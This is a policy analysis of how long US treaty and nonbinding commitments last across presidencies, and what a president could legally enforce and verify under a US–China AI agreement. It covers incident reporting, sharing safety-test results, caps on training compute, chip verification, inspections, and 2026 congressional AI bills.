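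Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement in September 2016 without a vote in Congress. His administration argued that it could carry out the agreement's binding parts, such as the duty to report, under existing American law, and that the Senate had already approved the 1992 climate convention on which the agreement builds. The American target was to cut emissions 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025.

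Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement and immediately stop pursuing its emissions target. The legal withdrawal took longer because countries could not give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and notice took a year to take effect. The United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country was back in the agreement within a month. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect a year later.

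In Trump's first term, the Paris Agreement's binding exit clause kept the United States in the agreement for 41 months after he said it would leave. The delay made it easy for Biden to rejoin, but it did not preserve the US emissions target, which Trump had already dropped.

Domestic law slowed Trump's reversal in his second term. Biden had signed a climate law in 2022 with large tax credits for clean energy, and Trump could not repeal it alone. The credits stayed until July 2025, when a Republican Congress cut many of them. Trump also announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave the 1992 convention itself, even though the Senate had consented to joining it.

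### Three treaties the United States left

The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, by 88 votes to 2. George W. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, and in December 2001 he gave the six months' notice the treaty required to withdraw. Russia called this a mistake, but its main legal response was to abandon a nuclear treaty that had never taken effect.

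The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Senate approved it 93 to 5. The Obama administration accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, and Trump withdrew the United States from the treaty in August 2019. He also complained that China, which was not a party to the treaty, had many such missiles.

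The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 that the United States would withdraw, saying that Russia had restricted some flights. The withdrawal took effect that November, between Biden's election and his inauguration. Biden did not try to rejoin, and Russia left the following year.

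### Who decides to leave a treaty

The Constitution specifies how the United States joins a treaty but not how it leaves one. In the nineteenth century, presidents usually ended treaties together with Congress or the Senate. Over the twentieth century, they increasingly acted alone.

The main test came in December 1978, when Jimmy Carter recognised the government in Beijing and gave a year's notice that he was ending the defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses. A trial judge agreed, but an appeals court reversed the decision.

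In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case without deciding who was right. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that courts should leave to the president and Congress. Lewis Powell thought the courts might decide such a case, but only after Congress as a body had opposed the president. William Brennan alone would have ruled for Carter, because he thought the authority to end the treaty followed from the president's power to recognise foreign governments.

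Presidents have since acted as if they could withdraw from treaties alone, at least where the treaty allows an exit. In 2002 a judge dismissed a suit by 32 members of the House over withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Congress later required 120 days' warning before any notice to leave the Open Skies Treaty, but the administration gave notice without waiting. The Justice Department then called the requirement unconstitutional.

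In December 2023, Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law. If a president defied the ban, a court might be more willing to decide the case, because Congress and the president would be in the open conflict that Justice Powell found missing in Goldwater v. Carter (1979). Senators could attach a similar ban to an AI treaty, but no president has yet tested the one on NATO.

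### Nonbinding promises that lasted

In February 1972 President Nixon ended his visit to China with a joint statement, the Shanghai Communiqué. In it, the United States acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait considered Taiwan part of China, and said it did not challenge that position. The two governments stated their views separately on the other issues where they disagreed.

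The policy that began with the communiqué has survived ten changes of president. The most open challenge came in December 2016, when President-elect Trump asked why the United States should keep to it without a trade deal in return. Two months later he told Xi Jinping that he would honour it. Dropping it could have caused a crisis over Taiwan, which leaders of both American parties wanted to avoid.

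A more demanding promise to China fared worse. In a 1982 communiqué, Ronald Reagan's administration said it intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually. Ten years later George H. W. Bush, who had been Reagan's vice president, approved the sale of 150 fighter aircraft to the island during his re-election campaign. American officials denied breaking the promise because they had always tied it to China's peaceful conduct, but China disagreed. Both communiqués were nonbinding statements between the same two governments, but only the 1982 one required the United States to change its behaviour.

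The Missile Technology Control Regime has lasted since 1987. Congress strengthened it in 1990 with a law that penalises companies for trading in the missile technology the regime covers. Presidents have loosened the regime rather than leave it. In 2020 Trump reinterpreted its rules to make large, slow drones easier to export. He did not need the other members' consent because the rules were nonbinding.

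### Comparing the cases

| Commitment | Form | Support in Congress | Basis in domestic law | Cost of leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Communiqué, 1972 | Nonbinding | Broad | Little | Very high | Still in place |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Treaty | 88–2 in the Senate | Little | Low by 2001 | US left in 2002 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | Nonbinding | Broad | Sanctions law | Moderate | Still in place, looser |
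| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | Treaty | 93–5 in the Senate | Little | Low, if Russia was cheating | US left in 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Treaty | Broad at first | Little | Moderate, mainly to allies | US left in 2020 |
| Iran deal, 2015 | Nonbinding | Majorities against | Temporary waivers | Low at first | US left in 2018 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Binding, with a nonbinding target | Divided by party | Mostly regulations until 2022 | Low | US left twice |

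The downsides of leaving each agreement are rough judgements about how they looked to the president at the time. Paris is the most useful case for separating legal form from political support. It was binding but had little Republican support, and the next Republican president withdrew from it, as he did from the Iran deal. The Shanghai Communiqué was nonbinding but had support in both parties, and it lasted. Both cases suggest that political support matters more than legal form.

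The three treaties also suggest that broad support helps agreements last. Each survived at least two changes of party in the White House before a president withdrew from it, whereas the Iran deal and the Paris target survived none. The treaties' legal force may have helped. But an agreement needs broad support to win 67 votes in the Senate, and that support would also help protect it afterwards, so we cannot tell from these cases how much legal force contributed.

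These exits also can't show how often American commitments fail, because famous exits are easy to find, while thousands of binding and nonbinding agreements have passed from one president to the next unnoticed. Trump made all of the exits except the one in 2002, so they aren't independent of one another and may show more about him than about the United States.

### What this means for an AI commitment

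A foreign government should assume that an AI promise resting on one president's authority could end at the next inauguration, unless the opposing US political party also supports it. The US–China channel for AI incidents has a good chance of outlasting Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, because it requires little of either government and Democratic senators have already asked for firmer arrangements with China. A cap on AI training that only one US party supported would be much less likely to survive, even if it were legally binding.

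Chinese negotiators should also be wary of a bargain like Iran's, in which Iran took steps that were hard to undo while the United States signed temporary sanctions waivers. If China dismantled data centres in return for American export licences for chips, a new president could cancel the licences in a day. Both countries would be safer exchanging steps that they could reverse at about the same speed, such as pausing training runs.

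A law passed by Congress would give more protection, but presidents sometimes decline to enforce laws. The Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores, but in 2025 Trump repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it. Chinese officials would have good reason to ask who could sue if a president did the same with a law on AI training.

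Even if a binding agreement did not stop a president from leaving, its notice period could be valuable. Six months' warning, for example, would give China time to restart its own training before it fell much further behind. A nonbinding agreement can include a notice period too, but a president who wanted to surprise a rival could ignore it without breaking the law.

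## What a president could enforce and verify without new law

A president who intends to keep an AI promise may still lack the power to keep it. Private companies train most of the advanced AI in the United States, and a nonbinding agreement gives the president no new authority over them. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor any law allowed the seizure. A president who ordered OpenAI to stop a training run would likewise need a law that authorized the order.

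The president controls the government's computers and could immediately promise to limit the AI models that the Pentagon or the national laboratories train. But that promise would not cover the companies that build the most capable models.

### The powers that already exist

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or technology abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended these controls to the weights (the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, just before companies had to comply. Export controls are strong, but they don't cover a company that trains a model in Texas with American staff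 and keeps it there.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can block transactions in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. In 2024 the Commerce Department relied on the Act to propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, but it did not finish the rule before Joe Biden left office. The Act is a poor basis for controlling an American company's training, because both the company and the danger would be domestic. In February 2026 the Supreme Court also held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, so the justices might well resist another ambitious use of it.

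The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president more power over companies inside the country. It lets the president demand information from them, make them fill defence orders before other orders, and allocate scarce materials. Biden used the power to demand information in 2023, when he ordered AI developers to report their largest training runs and their safety test results. Critics said that a law about war production did not authorize such an order. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, before any court had settled the question. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress keeps renewing them.

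Government contracts are the simplest tool. An agency that buys AI services can require the seller to report incidents within a day or to give government testers access. But a company can avoid these conditions by not selling to the government, and conditions that cover a contractor's whole business are legally risky. When Biden required contractors' employees to get vaccinated against Covid-19 in 2021, federal courts blocked the order in much of the country.

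Trump has relied more on persuasion. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House has since told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They also say the administration already, in effect, requires companies to get its approval before releasing an advanced model.

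A president can get AI companies to do more than the statutes give him power to require, because the companies want contracts, export licences and goodwill from the government. A foreign government would be unwise to depend on this, because a company that fell out with the White House could refuse and might win in court.

### Reporting incidents to another government

The US government can warn China about an AI incident only if someone has told it about the incident. California already collects some of this information. Under SB 53, a state law passed in 2025, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. California may pass the reports on to the federal government.

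*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere. In this case, it could affect what Washington can tell Beijing. But the law's 15-day reporting deadline is far too slow for an emergency channel, and its definition of a critical incident is narrow. A break-in that injured nobody, like the one at Hugging Face in July, might not count.

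A president could try to fill the gap with the Defense Production Act or contract clauses. Biden's Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports under the Act, and a standing duty to report within hours would be easier than that to challenge as a misuse of the Act. Companies whose models have escaped or whose systems have been hacked often have their own reasons to call the authorities, though not always to call quickly.

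The safest promise would be to warn China within 24 hours of the government learning of an incident, rather than within 24 hours of the incident itself. A president could be fairly sure of keeping that promise. Trade secrets would rarely be an obstacle, since officials can usefully describe what a model is doing and how to block it without explaining how the company built it. The weakness is that a government that didn't want to warn anyone could avoid learning about incidents.

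### Sharing the results of safety tests

Biden's order showed one way to get test results from companies. Passing them to another government is harder, for three legal reasons:

- The Defense Production Act protects information that a company asks the government to keep confidential. Officials may disclose it only if the president determines that withholding it would harm national defence.
- The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets unless a law authorises it. A nonbinding agreement is not a law.
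- The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. If the government promises to keep a company's data secret and then reveals them, it may owe compensation.

A company's consent removes most of these problems, which is why the American and British institutes could test new models together in 2024. Agencies could ask for that consent in advance, in a contract or testing agreement that lets the government share results with named countries. The president would then not have to bargain with the company each time.

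Without the company's consent, a president could probably still promise to share a summary of test results, such as whether a model gave real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The full results would be more useful, but they might reveal how the company trained the model or which questions produced dangerous answers. Few officials would want to send China those details, even if the law allowed it.

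Both governments would also have to follow the same test procedures. An Environmental Protection Agency official told Bradley and colleagues that her agency might use a binding agreement for joint research if it had to be sure that certain procedures were followed. Joint AI tests might also need a binding agreement, although it would not by itself give the government a company's data.

### Capping the computing used in training

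No existing law clearly lets a president cap how much computing an American company uses to train a model, but a president could try several indirect routes. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, so the president might use emergency powers to block deliveries to any company that exceeded the cap, though the company could still use the chips it already had. The president might claim that chips were scarce and allocate them to defence work, but the Defense Production Act requires specific findings before the government controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Agencies could also refuse to buy from companies that broke the cap, but the richest companies might accept losing those sales.

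Each of these routes would lead to a lawsuit. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and halting the largest AI companies' training would surely be such a decision. A judge could suspend the cap within weeks, and China would then be keeping to a limit that American companies could ignore.

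The companies might agree to a cap voluntarily, especially since the heads of several backed a slowdown in September. But competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. The Defense Production Act could partly solve this, because it lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. Congress wrote that provision to expand defence supplies and preparedness, so using it to limit production would stretch its purpose. The agreement would also still be voluntary, so any company could leave.

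A president who lacks a power can promise to ask Congress for it. In June 2000, when the United States and Russia issued a joint statement on disposing of plutonium from weapons, the Clinton administration said only that it intended to seek more money from Congress. A president could make the same kind of promise about a cap on AI training. It would be honest, but it would give China little reason to stop its own training in return.

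### How governments could check each other

Even if both governments could impose a cap, each would want to know whether the other had imposed one. Larger training runs are easier to find. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 110,000 Nvidia H100 chips to finish in 100 days, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume for those chips. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 150 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only about 110 chips to finish in the same time, and those fit in one room. Either run would take fewer chips if they were newer models.

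Researchers have proposed several ways of checking, which require very different kinds of access:

| Method | What it can show | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are | Usually none |
| Records of chip sales and shipments | How many chips each company has | Companies' confidential records |
| Inspectors in data centres | Whether the declared chips are there and what they are doing | Private property, perhaps trade secrets |
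| Chips that report their own use | Where a chip is, and perhaps whether it is training a model | The maker's cooperation and the owner's permission |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and banned research | Staff who are free to talk |

Verification would naturally start with counting chips, since inspectors could track new ones from the factory. Older chips are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues propose finding them with a combination of sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, electricity use and surprise inspections. A president could demand some of the American records under export control law or the Defense Production Act, but giving them to China would raise the same trade-secret problems as sharing test results.

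Inspectors cannot tell from a chip count what the chips are doing. The same data centre can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and a training cap would cover only the training. Scher and colleagues therefore expect inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment would limit that access because it protects businesses as well as homes. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. The Court makes exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing, but data centres are unlikely to qualify. A president could invite Chinese inspectors into a government data centre, but would need the owner's consent or a law to send them into a company's.

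Hardware that reports its use could make inspections less intrusive. A chip's location is the easiest thing to verify. Because a signal cannot travel faster than light, a chip that responds to a trusted server in Singapore within a few thousandths of a second cannot be in Beijing. Verifying what a chip is computing is much harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes security features inside the chips and separate monitoring devices attached to them, and concludes that most of the technology still has to be built or properly tested. The Commerce Department could make such features a condition of export licences. For chips that stay in the United States, the president would probably need either the companies' agreement or a new law.

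Arms control is only a partial model for verifying an AI agreement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how, under the first START treaty, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors could stay around the clock at certain missile plants and check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. Such checks would be harder to apply to AI chips, which fit in a suitcase. AI inspections could also require access to a commercial product whose entire value a thief could copy onto a drive, a risk that inspectors at missile plants did not create.

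American companies would probably resist checks. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected them under the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect companies' proprietary information. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme went undetected under the convention until defectors exposed it.

### Inspections backed by a law

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a government can open private companies to foreign inspectors. Ordinary factories make chemicals that can be used in either pesticides or weapons, so inspectors from the convention's international body have to visit them. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, and the United States joined at once. But no law required American companies to let the inspectors in until Congress passed one in October 1998. Inspections of commercial plants began in 2000.

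The law requires companies to keep records and report on certain chemicals. If an owner refuses to admit inspectors for a routine visit, officials can get an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of a crime. For a "challenge" inspection, which another country can request if it suspects cheating, they need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The law also gives companies' secrets special protection and lets a company sue the United States over certain losses that inspectors cause.

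Congress also let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Those clauses protect the United States, but they give other countries an excuse to copy them. No country appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspections also do not guarantee compliance. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and used chemical weapons afterwards.

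A similar law for AI could require companies to declare large data centres, provide for warrants, and specify what inspectors may see and copy. It would also have to exempt the inspectors from export controls, since showing them the equipment could otherwise count as an export. Although the convention was legally binding, no American factories were opened to inspection under it until Congress passed a law to carry it out. Congress could pass the same kind of law for a nonbinding agreement.

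### Inspections under a nonbinding text

The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990, replaced the Stockholm agreement on military exercises in Europe. It is nonbinding, yet its 57 participants promise to exchange detailed information about their armed forces every year and to accept inspections. Under the 2011 version, a country can have up to four inspectors in a suspicious area within 36 hours of asking, and they can stay for 48 hours. No country has to accept more than three such inspections a year, and the host may keep inspectors out of sensitive places.

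These inspections worked for years without legal force because governments controlled what the inspectors came to see. A defence minister can open a training ground without asking a company or a judge. The United States also did not have to open its own territory, because the document covers Europe and parts of Asia but not North America. American inspectors could visit Russia, but Russian inspectors could visit American forces only in Europe.

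The system failed before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. That February, Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activity to demand that Russia explain its troops near the Ukrainian border. Russia gave no explanation and invaded within two weeks. A treaty might have done no better, since by August 2022 Russia had stopped American inspections under New START, which was binding.

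A fifth of the formal nonbinding agreements in Bradley and colleagues' database mention inspections, but a word search cannot show how many inspections took place or who allowed them. Many of these agreements probably concern inspections of places that regulators already have legal power to enter. For AI, a president could immediately promise similar inspections of government computers, but could promise inspections of commercial data centres only if the owners agreed.

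### What the 2026 proposals would change

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A president could start on much of this with existing research budgets, though the letter would not give the president any power over companies. A promise to cap training needs better tools than those now available. If American and Chinese engineers developed monitoring devices together, each government might be more willing to trust the devices.

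In June, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued that Trump's executive order on AI should require safety testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, goes further and proposes a new law. Companies would assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they sell, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block training runs as well as releases. In the newsletter article *AI*, Parekh (2026) calls this "something close to a license to train".

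A president with those powers could keep promises to report incidents and could obtain test results, though the law would also have to allow officials to share them abroad. It is less certain that the president could enforce a fixed cap on computing, because Amodei prefers to block models that reach a dangerous level of ability without matching safeguards. His rule makes more sense for a domestic regulator because it targets the danger itself, but it would be harder for China to check. Satellites and chip counts can help show whether a company exceeds a computing limit, but somebody has to test a model to find out what it can do.

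Amodei also wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Two governments could promise each other the same wait, but only people inside the companies could see whether researchers were respecting it. The embedded evaluators would be well placed to check, provided the other government believed them.

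Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* in July that the bill could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing advanced AI. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it, and Hashim and colleagues compare the new version with Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan draft called the SAFE AI Act, two competing bills that appeared in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

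The differences matter for what a president could promise abroad:

- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards. It would help a president promise evaluations and stop a particular dangerous model, but probably not enforce a general cap.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A president could promise that no American company would release one without passing agreed tests. Approval at release comes too late to limit training.
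- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. It would also let officials set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Computing is an input, so of the three bills this one comes closest to making a cap enforceable.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that an earlier Senate draft would have overridden them. A federal law that cancelled California's incident reports without replacing them would leave a president with less to tell other governments.

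House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House has considered giving its voluntary accord legal force, which might make a narrower law possible.

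The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt dangerous work, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, a president probably could not enforce a general cap on training until the autumn of 2028, a few months before Trump's term ends.
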